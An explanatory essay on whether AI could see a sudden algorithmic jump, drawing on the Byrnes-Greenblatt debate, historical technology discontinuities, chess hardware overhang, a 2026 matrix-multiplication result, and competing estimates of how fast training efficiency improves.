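Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about whether developers could combine the old and new methods. Greenblatt thinks they would also train a brain-like system on vast amounts of human text, which would produce useful results earlier and make progress more gradual. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way. If Alice automatically repeated whatever Bob said in a given situation, she would stop asking what he meant. Byrnes suggested that language models are roughly like the older Go programs, and the new method like AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that the older programs were already quite good, and that AlphaGo's successors used a great deal of computation. Applied to AI, the comparison implies that language models would do a large part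 of human work before the new method arrives, which does not fit the brain-in-a-basement scenario.

Another commenter used evolution to argue that progress will be gradual. The commenter reasoned that evolution can keep a change only if it helps straight away, so the brain must consist of many innovations, perhaps twenty, that were each useful on their own. Researchers might find these one at a time, with expensive or mediocre AGI along the way. A reply in the same thread compares the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine step by step from cruder machines, but someone who copies the parts of a modern one in arbitrary order may get nothing that works until the last part is in. This could happen with AI if researchers were copying the brain, but most are building on what already works.

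### Learning from small datasets

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest to train language models on at most 100 million words, directly tests how well machines can learn from little data. The word limit lies within Frank's range for a 20-year-old. The second round, in 2024, drew 31 submissions, and the best combined two ways of training, predicting the next word and filling in blanks. The organisers also found that performance rose strongly with training compute even though the amount of text was fixed, so some of the entrants' data efficiency came from using more computation.

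NanoGPT Slowrun, a newer contest that the research group Q Labs started in 2026, makes that trade explicit by fixing the training text at 100 million tokens and leaving compute unlimited. Within weeks, according to Q Labs, the winning entry, a set of models with 18 billion parameters in total, had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, making it ten times as data-efficient. It was about 3,600 times larger than the 5 million parameters recommended for that much text by the Chinchilla study's rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

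The Chinchilla formula suggests how far sheer size can go. When a developer divides a compute budget between parameters and data in the best way,

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

With the study's fitted values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the parameter term in the loss is then 0.82 times the data term. If the number of parameters grows without limit, the parameter term disappears, and the data term can grow 1.82-fold before the loss returns to its starting value. D can therefore shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Researchers fitted the formula to ordinary models, so its behaviour at infinite size is only a rough guide. But it suggests that making today's models bigger would remove about one of the five or six factors of ten that separate them from people.

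Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, thinks larger networks might help far more if training also changed. *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* proposes that the brain is an enormously oversized network that learns in very large, noisy steps. Such a network would perform poorly until almost the end of training and memorise little, then settle on a solution that generalises well. If this is right, researchers who judge small experiments by their early results could repeatedly overlook the method. Gwern also considers whether children learn efficiently because they choose what to explore. In theory that could explain the entire efficiency gap, but Gwern observes that what children choose doesn't look like especially good data.

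Investors are now funding research into a more efficient learner, which makes it harder to say that nobody is looking for one. Flapping Airplanes, a company founded to train models on far less data, raised $180 million in January 2026.

These results don't directly test Byrnes's claim, because the contestants used close relatives of today's language models, and Byrnes thinks those are the wrong place to look for a far more efficient learner. With known methods, contestants cut the text they needed tenfold by using much more computation on each token. Byrnes's claim requires large savings in both text and computation at once.

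### What a brain proves

The human brain can learn to do science from a few hundred million words at most, within a couple of decades and on very little power. A physical system can therefore learn to do science from far less text than today's AI models train on.

But the brain may not use an algorithm that we lack. One critic of Byrnes cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The critic also notes that several alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most language models, now match it but don't substantially exceed it. These designs may all have reached a common limit, with most of the remaining gains coming from scale, or they may all be variations on one idea and share its weakness.

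The brain's existence also doesn't show that researchers will find its method soon. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find it and drew on far more experience than a single lifetime provides. Some commenters on Byrnes's essay therefore give weight to both the compute of a lifetime and the compute of evolution when they guess how much AGI will take. The genome's small size limits how much knowledge evolution could pass on to each child, but we can infer little from it about how long the search for that genome took, or how long researchers will need to repeat it. Researchers can use neuroscience, which evolution couldn't, but Byrnes points out that decades of neuroscience have produced dozens of contradictory theories of the cortex.

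The brain's method may or may not suit existing chips, and people draw opposite lessons from the brain's efficiency. Byrnes thinks it shows how much room there is for improvement. A commenter on his essay brings up Jacob Cannell, who has argued that the brain already works close to the physical limits on energy-efficient computing of its kind. If that is right, the brain uses little energy largely because its hardware is so efficient, and software that copies it would still need a lot of computing hardware. The commenter, who mostly agrees with Cannell, adds that GPUs are fast at arithmetic but slow at moving data to and from memory, while the brain's strength is its vast number of connections.

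The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Storing one byte for each would take at least 100 terabytes, roughly the memory of 1,250 H100 GPUs at 80 gigabytes each. Byrnes would answer that the computation the brain performs is what matters, and that a machine may not need to store a number for every synapse.

But if the calculation is right, nobody could train an AGI in a basement, and Byrnes's fear of tens of thousands of capable groups around the world would be much less warranted. The algorithmic overhang would remain, because the largest AI companies each own hundreds of times as many chips as the training would require.

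## Have stored-up inputs caused jumps in other technologies and older software?

The brain suggests that a better way of learning exists, but it doesn't show whether researchers would find it suddenly. We have some historical evidence on that question. Some technologies have stalled while something they depended on kept improving, and programmers can run today's software on old computers to see how much computing power the old programs wasted.

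### Technologies that stood still while an input improved

Many technologies depend on one important input, as cars do on engines and AI does on chips. If a war or a ban stops work on the technology while the input keeps improving, a burst of catch-up growth might follow. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for this pattern and answered the title's question with "No".

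Heninger examined several hundred graphs, most of them on a technology's cost and output, from 21 case studies AI Impacts had already compiled and a database with 135 entries. To count, a technology needed a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the trend because of the better input. Heninger also considered products that governments had banned and later legalized, such as alcohol in the United States. There were no good figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after Prohibition, but Americans drank less afterwards, which doesn't suggest that it had suddenly become much cheaper.

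The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and there was little progress until 1963, because the Second World War had turned industry to other things. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get the engines until after 1958. A jet car took the record in 1963, and speeds rose very fast for two years, though not quite to the old trend, before progress stopped again. Heninger points out that even the most expensive record cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. If the record had mattered more, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car earlier. By that reasoning, AI companies should leave far fewer available improvements unused than racing drivers did.

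Readers of the study suggested another case, the US Navy between the world wars. Treaties limited warship building while aircraft improved greatly, and by one reader's count, which gave small carriers less weight, the navy's carrier fleet grew about eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger checked the tonnage of many countries' navies and saw something like an overhang for the United States, possibly one for Italy, and none for the other great powers. But a naval history blogger convinced Heninger that the data were unreliable, and some figures seemed to be off by a factor of ten. The size of a navy also depends mostly on how much a country chooses to spend. The United States built so many carriers because it was at war, so the case is weak evidence about what happens to technology that treaties have held back.

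Nuclear power is harder to classify. American reactors were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. If the trend had continued, reactors would now be a million times cheaper than they are, but Heninger notes that even advocates of nuclear power hope only for a tenfold saving from looser rules. One commenter replied that nuclear power is clearly in an overhang, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. With looser rules, the commenter would expect slow growth while the industry rebuilt its workforce and suppliers, followed by some catching up, rather than a sudden jump. Nuclear power may be a poor guide to AI, though, because a new training method that ran on existing chips could be used without building anything first.

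Another difference has the opposite effect and would make a jump in AI smaller. Aircraft makers kept improving jet engines regardless of what happened to racing cars, but AI companies are among the main buyers of AI chips, so chips would improve more slowly if AI stalled for long.

Heninger was studying what might follow a pause imposed on AI from outside, and so excluded technologies that had stalled because their designs were hard to improve. Those technologies are more relevant to an algorithmic overhang. The capacity of optical fibre, for example, grew through a series of cable designs, each of which improved quickly and then levelled off. Most new designs needed one significant change, but the fourth generation needed three at once. It came late, and capacity then grew unusually fast, but only enough to return to its earlier trend. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to arrive in a similar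 way but to go far beyond AI's earlier trend.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts also searched more broadly for sudden progress from any cause. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in 21 areas. The researchers started from around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped (AI Impacts, 2019).

For each new data point, the researchers calculated how many years early it had arrived. Suppose a measure was at 600 five years ago and was rising by 2 a year. A new record of 800 would represent 100 years of progress at that rate, made in five years, so it would be 95 years early. They counted anything more than ten years early as a discontinuity, then judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to be meaningful.

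*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 discontinuities, 39 of them equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Many came from sparse or noisy data, and only ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. The paper also describes the causes.

| Event | Measure | Years early | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, c. 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | First of five record pyramids in about a century |
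| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | An engineer's ambition; the ship lost money |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable replaced ships, but failed after about a month |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Years of fundraising after the first failure |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians |
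| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft became able to fly far enough |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | A new theory of bridge design and a busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics and a huge budget |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets became able to fly far enough |
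| Yttrium-based ceramic, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | A new class of materials |

Transatlantic flight is the best example of stored-up progress. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Aircraft got faster over the next 16 years, but this had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic because none had the range. When one could make the crossing, it flew at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Gradual improvement in aircraft had produced a sudden jump in the crossing record.

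Grace thinks anyone watching rockets could have predicted the 1957 jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to be going extremely fast when its engines stop to reach another continent, and rockets were improving much faster than planes. AI could have a similar jump if a new learning method improved steadily in small experiments and then overtook the leading models. The jump would surprise anyone who followed only the leading models, though people who followed the experiments might have predicted it.

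The superconductor followed a surprise in basic science. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductors that worked more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected kind of ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, and a year later a related material worked above 90 degrees. The record temperature had been rising by about 0.4 degrees a year and then rose by 5.7 a year. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation, but it suggests that a jump in AI could mark the start of a faster trend.

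About a third of the trends had a clear jump equal to over a century of earlier progress, but the researchers had picked trends they suspected of jumping, so the share among technologies in general is probably lower. Jumps were also much more common in features that are not the main point of a product. Measures of such features, like the size of a ship, had 4.6 discontinuities each on average, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Engineers can build a much larger ship than anyone needs, as they did with the *Great Eastern*. AI developers, however, compete directly on how much capability they get from their chips, so training efficiency should be among the smoother measures. AI Impacts thinks any particular technology is quite unlikely to jump. It doesn't find the arguments that AGI is different convincing, though it doesn't rule them out.

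The survey included two AI trends, and neither had a discontinuity. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a 2008 data point four years ahead of trend stands out. The researchers did not test the Transformer or reasoning models.

Ten years is also a high threshold for a field that moves as fast as AI. If researchers had been cutting the compute needed for a given capability threefold every year, a ten-year jump would take a 59,000-fold gain, so AI Impacts wouldn't have counted even an overnight thousandfold gain. The survey is good evidence that enormous jumps are rare, but it doesn't rule out a smaller jump that would be dangerous in AI.

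### New programs on old computers

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips made for chess, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, asked how much of that hardware a better program would have needed.

Hippke simulated 10,000 matches pitting Stockfish 8, a strong chess program from 2016, against older programs and slowed-down versions of itself. Hippke imitated slower computers by limiting how many positions the program could examine. Stockfish reached Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2,850, at 68 million instructions per second. A 486 desktop processor introduced in 1994 could run 70 million. With the right program, an ordinary desktop computer could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke puts the largest gap between the old and new programs at two to three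 orders of magnitude in compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

The gap is smaller on even older machines, because no program can do much on a very slow computer. Neural-network programs also did worse on old hardware. Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on an old Pentium, and some networks may be too big to run on old machines at all. Hippke notes that if AGI similarly needs a new kind of hardware, existing chips won't add to the overhang.

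*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) proposes two matches between an old chess program and a new one. In the first, both run on the old program's hardware, and the tester reduces the new program's compute until the two play equally well. In the second, both run on new hardware, and the old program gets extra compute until it catches up. The compute ratio could be far larger in the second match, because programmers write for the computers they have, and part of a new program's advantage may exist only on new machines. The first match is more relevant to overhang, since it measures how much better the old hardware could have done with newer software. A comparison based on Hippke's data, using the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship, gave a ratio of about 50.

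Even that figure may overstate what anyone could have achieved in 1995. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes by having the program play huge numbers of games against itself, which would have taken far longer on the computers of the time. Researchers may need later hardware to discover a program that would have run well on earlier hardware. The experiment also measures how efficiently a finished program runs, and the computation needed to train an AI model could behave differently.

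Efficiency gains in other software have been even larger. The mathematician Martin Grötschel described a production-planning problem, in which the goal is to find the best schedule within limits such as machine time and materials. Solving it would have taken 82 years with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, which is about 43 million times faster. Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms.

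This is one problem, and others may have improved less. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider made a broader comparison of programs that check whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true at once. They ran 20-year-old programs on new computers and modern programs on 20-year-old computers, and concluded that better algorithms had contributed at least as much to the improvement as better hardware.

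All these gains were large, but they came in many steps. A 43,000-fold improvement over 15 years is roughly a doubling every year. The companies selling planning software achieved it over many releases by improving existing methods, adding some new ones, and simplifying problems before solving them. In chess, a gain of 100 to 1,000 times over about 20 years is 25% to 40% a year. With better planning software, the computers of 1988 could have achieved tens of thousands of times more, but that unused capacity did not produce a jump.

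### Faster matrix multiplication

In 2026 there was a sudden advance on an old algorithmic problem, how to multiply matrices with less work. Matrices are grids of numbers, and AI chips spend most of their time multiplying them. The textbook method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting large matrices into four blocks, each block into four smaller ones, and so on, and applying his method at each level reduces the work to about n^2.81.

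The smallest power that any method can approach is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. It must be at least 2, because a method has to produce n² numbers, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. But the computer scientist François Le Gall said in Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) that improvements since 1987 had been "small and … extremely difficult to obtain". By 2026 the record was 2.371177.

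In late September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is below 2.258, and on 2 October it lowered the upper bound to 9/4, or 2.25. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that several mathematicians reproduced the October result. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, which makes the exponent exactly 9/4. It also formalised that value in Lean, the language used for the Riemann hypothesis proof.

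The jump is very large by AI Impacts' method. The record fell by only about 0.004 from 2.3755 between 1987 and the summer of 2026. At that rate, reaching 2.25 would have taken around a thousand more years.

But the exponent describes only how the work grows as matrices get larger, and leaves out the constant that multiplies it. If the textbook method takes 2n³ operations and a new one takes a million times n^2.25, the new one needs fewer operations only when n is above about 40 million, which means a matrix with more than a quadrillion entries. At n = 10,000, which is large for a matrix in a neural network, the new method would need about 500 times as many operations.

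The million is invented, but the real constants are also huge. OpenAI's October proof established the exponent without constructing an actual algorithm. Shpilka (2026) supplied an explicit one in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructed another. The main step in Pass's method obtains c + 2 products of polynomials from c multiplications, at the price of slightly longer inputs. Repeating it many times gives any exponent above

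(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

For c = 10 this is 2.37, about the same as the old record, and for c = 100 it is 2.26. As c grows, the two logarithms approach 3/c and 2/c, so the expression approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. Getting close to 9/4 therefore takes a large c and many repetitions, and the basic block of the method becomes gigantic. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous. Maier also says the November result would not change practical computing.

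The lower bound doesn't restrict practical computing much either. According to OpenAI's November paper, any method must use at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, which is 500 million for n = 10,000. The textbook method uses a trillion multiplications at that size, so in principle the bound still allows a saving of up to 2,000-fold.

The case supports one part of Byrnes's view, because experts had worked on the problem for decades and missed a much better method. Pass gave a self-contained proof of that method within a month of OpenAI's announcement. But the sudden advance in theory gave AI companies no faster way to train a model. A new learning method could still save compute without speeding up matrix multiplication, by using fewer or smaller multiplications to learn the same thing.

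## How fast are AI training methods improving, and do the gains come smoothly?

Chess programs became 25% to 40% more efficient a year over about two decades. Methods for training AI models seem to be improving much faster. Most researchers who have tried to measure software progress find that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls several-fold every year. But their estimates range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and they disagree about how much of the improvement comes from better algorithms.

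### Two ways to measure software progress

Researchers work from each released model's launch date, test scores, and approximate training compute.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls one way to measure this progress "lines on a graph". Researchers pick a capability level, find the first model that reached it, and then find each later model that reached it with less training compute than any model before. They plot these models' training compute against time and draw a line through the points. The slope shows how fast the compute requirement is falling.

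In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher used this approach on models from 2023 to 2025. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute.) Scher took compute figures from Epoch AI and measured capability with an index that averages ten common benchmarks. For each level on the index, Scher fitted a separate line to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach that level fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to levels with more models was nearly 60-fold. As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on the tests with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute requirement would fall 40-fold in a year.

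The other approach is a statistical model that links capability, compute and release date. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each AI model. They then assumed that

C = k × log F + b

Here C is the capability score, F is training compute, k is how much capability rises as compute grows, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models in one generation share a training recipe. Once they had k, they could work out b for other models and see how fast it was rising. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of

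exp(Δb / k)

Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The average k was 0.168, so the requirement fell about 6-fold a year.

The result is fragile because k appears in an exponent. The Llama 2 models alone give a k of 0.20 and a 4-fold fall, while the Llama 3.1 models give a k of 0.12 and a 20-fold fall. Across all three generations, the estimates ranged from 1-fold to 50-fold. The researchers had only twelve models to estimate k from. They also tried two other methods. Lines on a graph gave a median of 10-fold, and a simple regression of capability on compute and date gave 20-fold.

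The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell 3-fold each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) found about the same rate using a different measure of capability, the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

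In February 2026 Ho reviewed all these estimates and gave a best guess of 10-fold a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Ho warned that this guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3- to 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 |
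| Ho and colleagues, statistical model | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, lines on a graph | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Ho and colleagues, simple regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold, best guess 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's 2026 best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The newest estimate is lower, but it mainly concerns inference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines one measure of how fast models are getting cheaper to run with three estimates for training, and arrives at a 2.5-fold improvement per year, with a range of about 1.5 to 7.5.

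Policy documents use different parts of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2- to 6-fold a year, from a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3- to 60-fold. The difference compounds. Suppose a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. After three years of improvement, training an equally capable model on one high-end gaming GPU would take over a thousand years if methods improved 3-fold a year, but less than two months if they improved 60-fold a year.

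### Why the estimates are so far apart

The researchers were partly measuring different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* covers pre-training up to 2023, while Scher's figure also includes gains from post-training, which developers have relied on much more since then.

Scher also measured catch-up, meaning how quickly someone reaches an existing level of capability with less compute. Catching up is easier than going first because competitors know the level is possible, may learn how it was reached, and can train on the leading model's answers (distillation). Progress at the frontier matters more for an overhang but is harder to measure, because we would need to know how well the old methods would have done with far more compute than anyone gave them. Ho and colleagues tried to get closer to the frontier by leaving out distilled models, but including them only lowered the estimate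 from 6-fold to 5-fold. Some distilled models probably remained, since developers often don't say whether they used distillation.

There is also very little data. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, did about as well on tests, and used about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would show 244 million-fold (5^12) progress a year. The lines Scher fitted gave rates from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year.

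One critic argued that Scher's result rested mainly on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models whose developers probably used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If an inefficient model is the first to reach a level of capability, later models with ordinary efficiency make progress look faster than it was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached Grok 3's level about a week later with what Epoch AI estimates was much less compute, although training methods had not become many times more efficient in that week. When Scher repeated the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold.

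The critic accepted that the two models weren't the main cause, but still considered the method unreliable because its results varied so widely. Scher and the critic made fairly similar forecasts. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026, and the critic predicted about 13-fold.

Statistical models avoid some of this noise by making assumptions, which can be wrong. The 2024 model assumed that every company has equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill argues that this assumption could distort the result in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower. Compute and algorithms have also improved together, so it is hard to tell which of them made a model better.

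All these estimates also rely on benchmark scores, and companies can train models to do well on particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing models' scores on benchmarks that AI companies report with scores on benchmarks they don't. Models did better on the reported ones by the equivalent of two or three months of progress, which could have been chance. The comparison doesn't settle whether benchmarks as a whole overstate how much models have improved at real work.

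### New algorithms, better data or better tuning?

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If training methods had become 10 times as efficient each year, those behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' designs are.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides what people call algorithmic progress into five kinds:

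- Changes to the core learning algorithm. Byrnes thinks the Transformer was a huge improvement, but that everything since 2018 adds up to less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. Perhaps 3-fold comes from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token.
- Methods that let a model handle much longer texts. Byrnes considers these very important but can't put a number on them.
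- Tuning for particular chips and training runs. This could make a hasty first version 20 times as fast, but it has a ceiling, because engineers can't use more than 100% of a chip.
- Better data, including examples written by experts and text generated by stronger models.
- Changes that make models able to do new things, such as reasoning at length or understanding images, and that are hard to express as efficiency.

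The boundaries are debatable. One commenter argues that reasoning training belongs with the learning algorithm, because it lets a small model match a much larger one. The commenter also notes that better algorithms produce better synthetic data, and that much of the new data would be useless without the accompanying training methods.

Byrnes checked the breakdown against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy says OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less, using eight H100 chips for three hours. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, tuning for 2.5 and better data for 8. These factors multiply to 600, but Byrnes chose them to show that the breakdown was plausible and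 didn't measure them.

If the split is about right, the yearly rate depends heavily on what we count:

| What counts | Fall in cost over seven years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including cheaper hardware | 600-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Algorithms, tuning and data | 100-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Algorithms and tuning | 12.5-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Algorithms alone | 5-fold | 1.3-fold |

The comparison is weak evidence about frontier models because GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most pre-training gains of the past decade to changes whose benefits grow with the amount of compute. Byrnes thinks this largely explains the 2024 estimate of 3-fold a year. If an old improvement helps more each time companies train a larger model, the added benefit can show up as new progress in a statistical analysis.

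Byrnes gives a different explanation for a figure of 4-fold a year from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. That rate would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, which Byrnes finds implausible, and he attributes the figure largely to double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and the share falls to 40% because the chips spend more time waiting for one another. If its engineers bring the share back to 60%, the company could call that a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but anyone who multiplies it by the growth in chips will count the same improvement twice.

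Commenters replied that Amodei was estimating the current rate, which may be higher than in earlier years. They also pointed out that the research Byrnes relied on left out dozens of newer techniques, and Byrnes raised the estimate for the core algorithm from 3–5-fold to 10-fold. Byrnes has never trained a language model and admits that Amodei knows far more about the subject. But one commenter's figures support the idea that gains from tuning are limited. Large training runs from 2019 to 2025 used 30% to 55% of their chips' theoretical speed, with no strong upward trend.

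Distillation probably explains much of the fall in the cost of running models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about 3-fold. Byrnes thinks most of that 3-fold comes from distillation, in which small models learn from ever-better large ones.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) made the strongest case that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. Millidge argued that Qwen3 performs vastly better than Llama 2, a much older model, despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. Millidge's explanation is that Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 saw huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Companies pay heavily for such data, and Millidge put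 the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers, at about $1 billion each.

Millidge suggested testing the idea by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave about a 15-fold gain, or 1.57-fold a year, compared with the 44-fold gain expected if the two had simply multiplied.

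This is the most direct evidence on the question, but the largest models in the experiment took only 10^19 FLOP to train, about two million times less than GPT-4. The researchers think better data may matter less for large models, which have more room to absorb low-quality text. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, for example by keeping training from breaking down as models grew. A comparison of small models can't show that benefit. The researchers also didn't test synthetic data or data written by experts.

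If most of the gains come from data, they should come fairly steadily, because companies have to collect, filter or pay for data, and each new skill needs more of it. A clever idea for generating data could still spread quickly, and automated researchers might speed up the search for good data by running many small tests.

Byrnes concludes instead that if the core algorithm has improved less than 10-fold since the Transformer arrived, researchers may get close to the best version of any given approach quite soon. Byrnes associates this view with Christiano, who guessed in 2018 that twenty good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, data and software tools of 2017, could nearly match the best machine learning of the day within three years. On this view, today's approach would have little algorithmic overhang left, while an entirely new one could reach its limit very fast. The first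 claim follows if Byrnes's numbers are right, but the second assumes that researchers would exhaust a new approach as quickly as this one, and a single approach is weak evidence for that.

### Did reasoning models cause a jump?

Progress can be smooth on average and still include large steps. Amodei says leading companies often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes about 2-fold, and "every once in a while" about 10-fold. The best-documented large step is the arrival of reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1.

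In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from this step. They plotted how GPT models' scores had risen with pre-training compute, and used the trend to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across three mathematics and science benchmarks and several pairs of models, the gain was equivalent to around 10 times as much pre-training compute, with a range from 1 to 100 times. Comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a similar result.

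The new training and letting the model think for longer each contributed a roughly 3-fold gain, or about half of the total in orders of magnitude. Ho and Berg think reasoning training added less than 20% to the compute spent on these models, but thinking for longer also takes more compute each time the model is used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as much text when it reasoned at length.

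The gain also depended on the task. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. For example, reasoning models did little better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. They improved most in areas like mathematics, where a program can check the answer and the result can serve as a training signal.

Progress then continued at a faster rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted the results of later models. On three of the four measures, the best fit was one straight line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models. The second line began with a one-off jump and was 2 to 3 times as steep. These three measures were Epoch's general capability index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, so they lean heavily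 towards mathematics and programming.

The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models had only five attempts at each task and couldn't use outside tools, and companies hadn't focused their training on that kind of work. But the researchers had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so they could have missed a change.

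The date of the acceleration is less clear than its size. Ho and colleagues date it to April 2024, months before any reasoning model came out. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives the same month for the general index but October 2024 for time horizons. The index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. In tests on artificial data, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm 38% of the time when nothing had changed.

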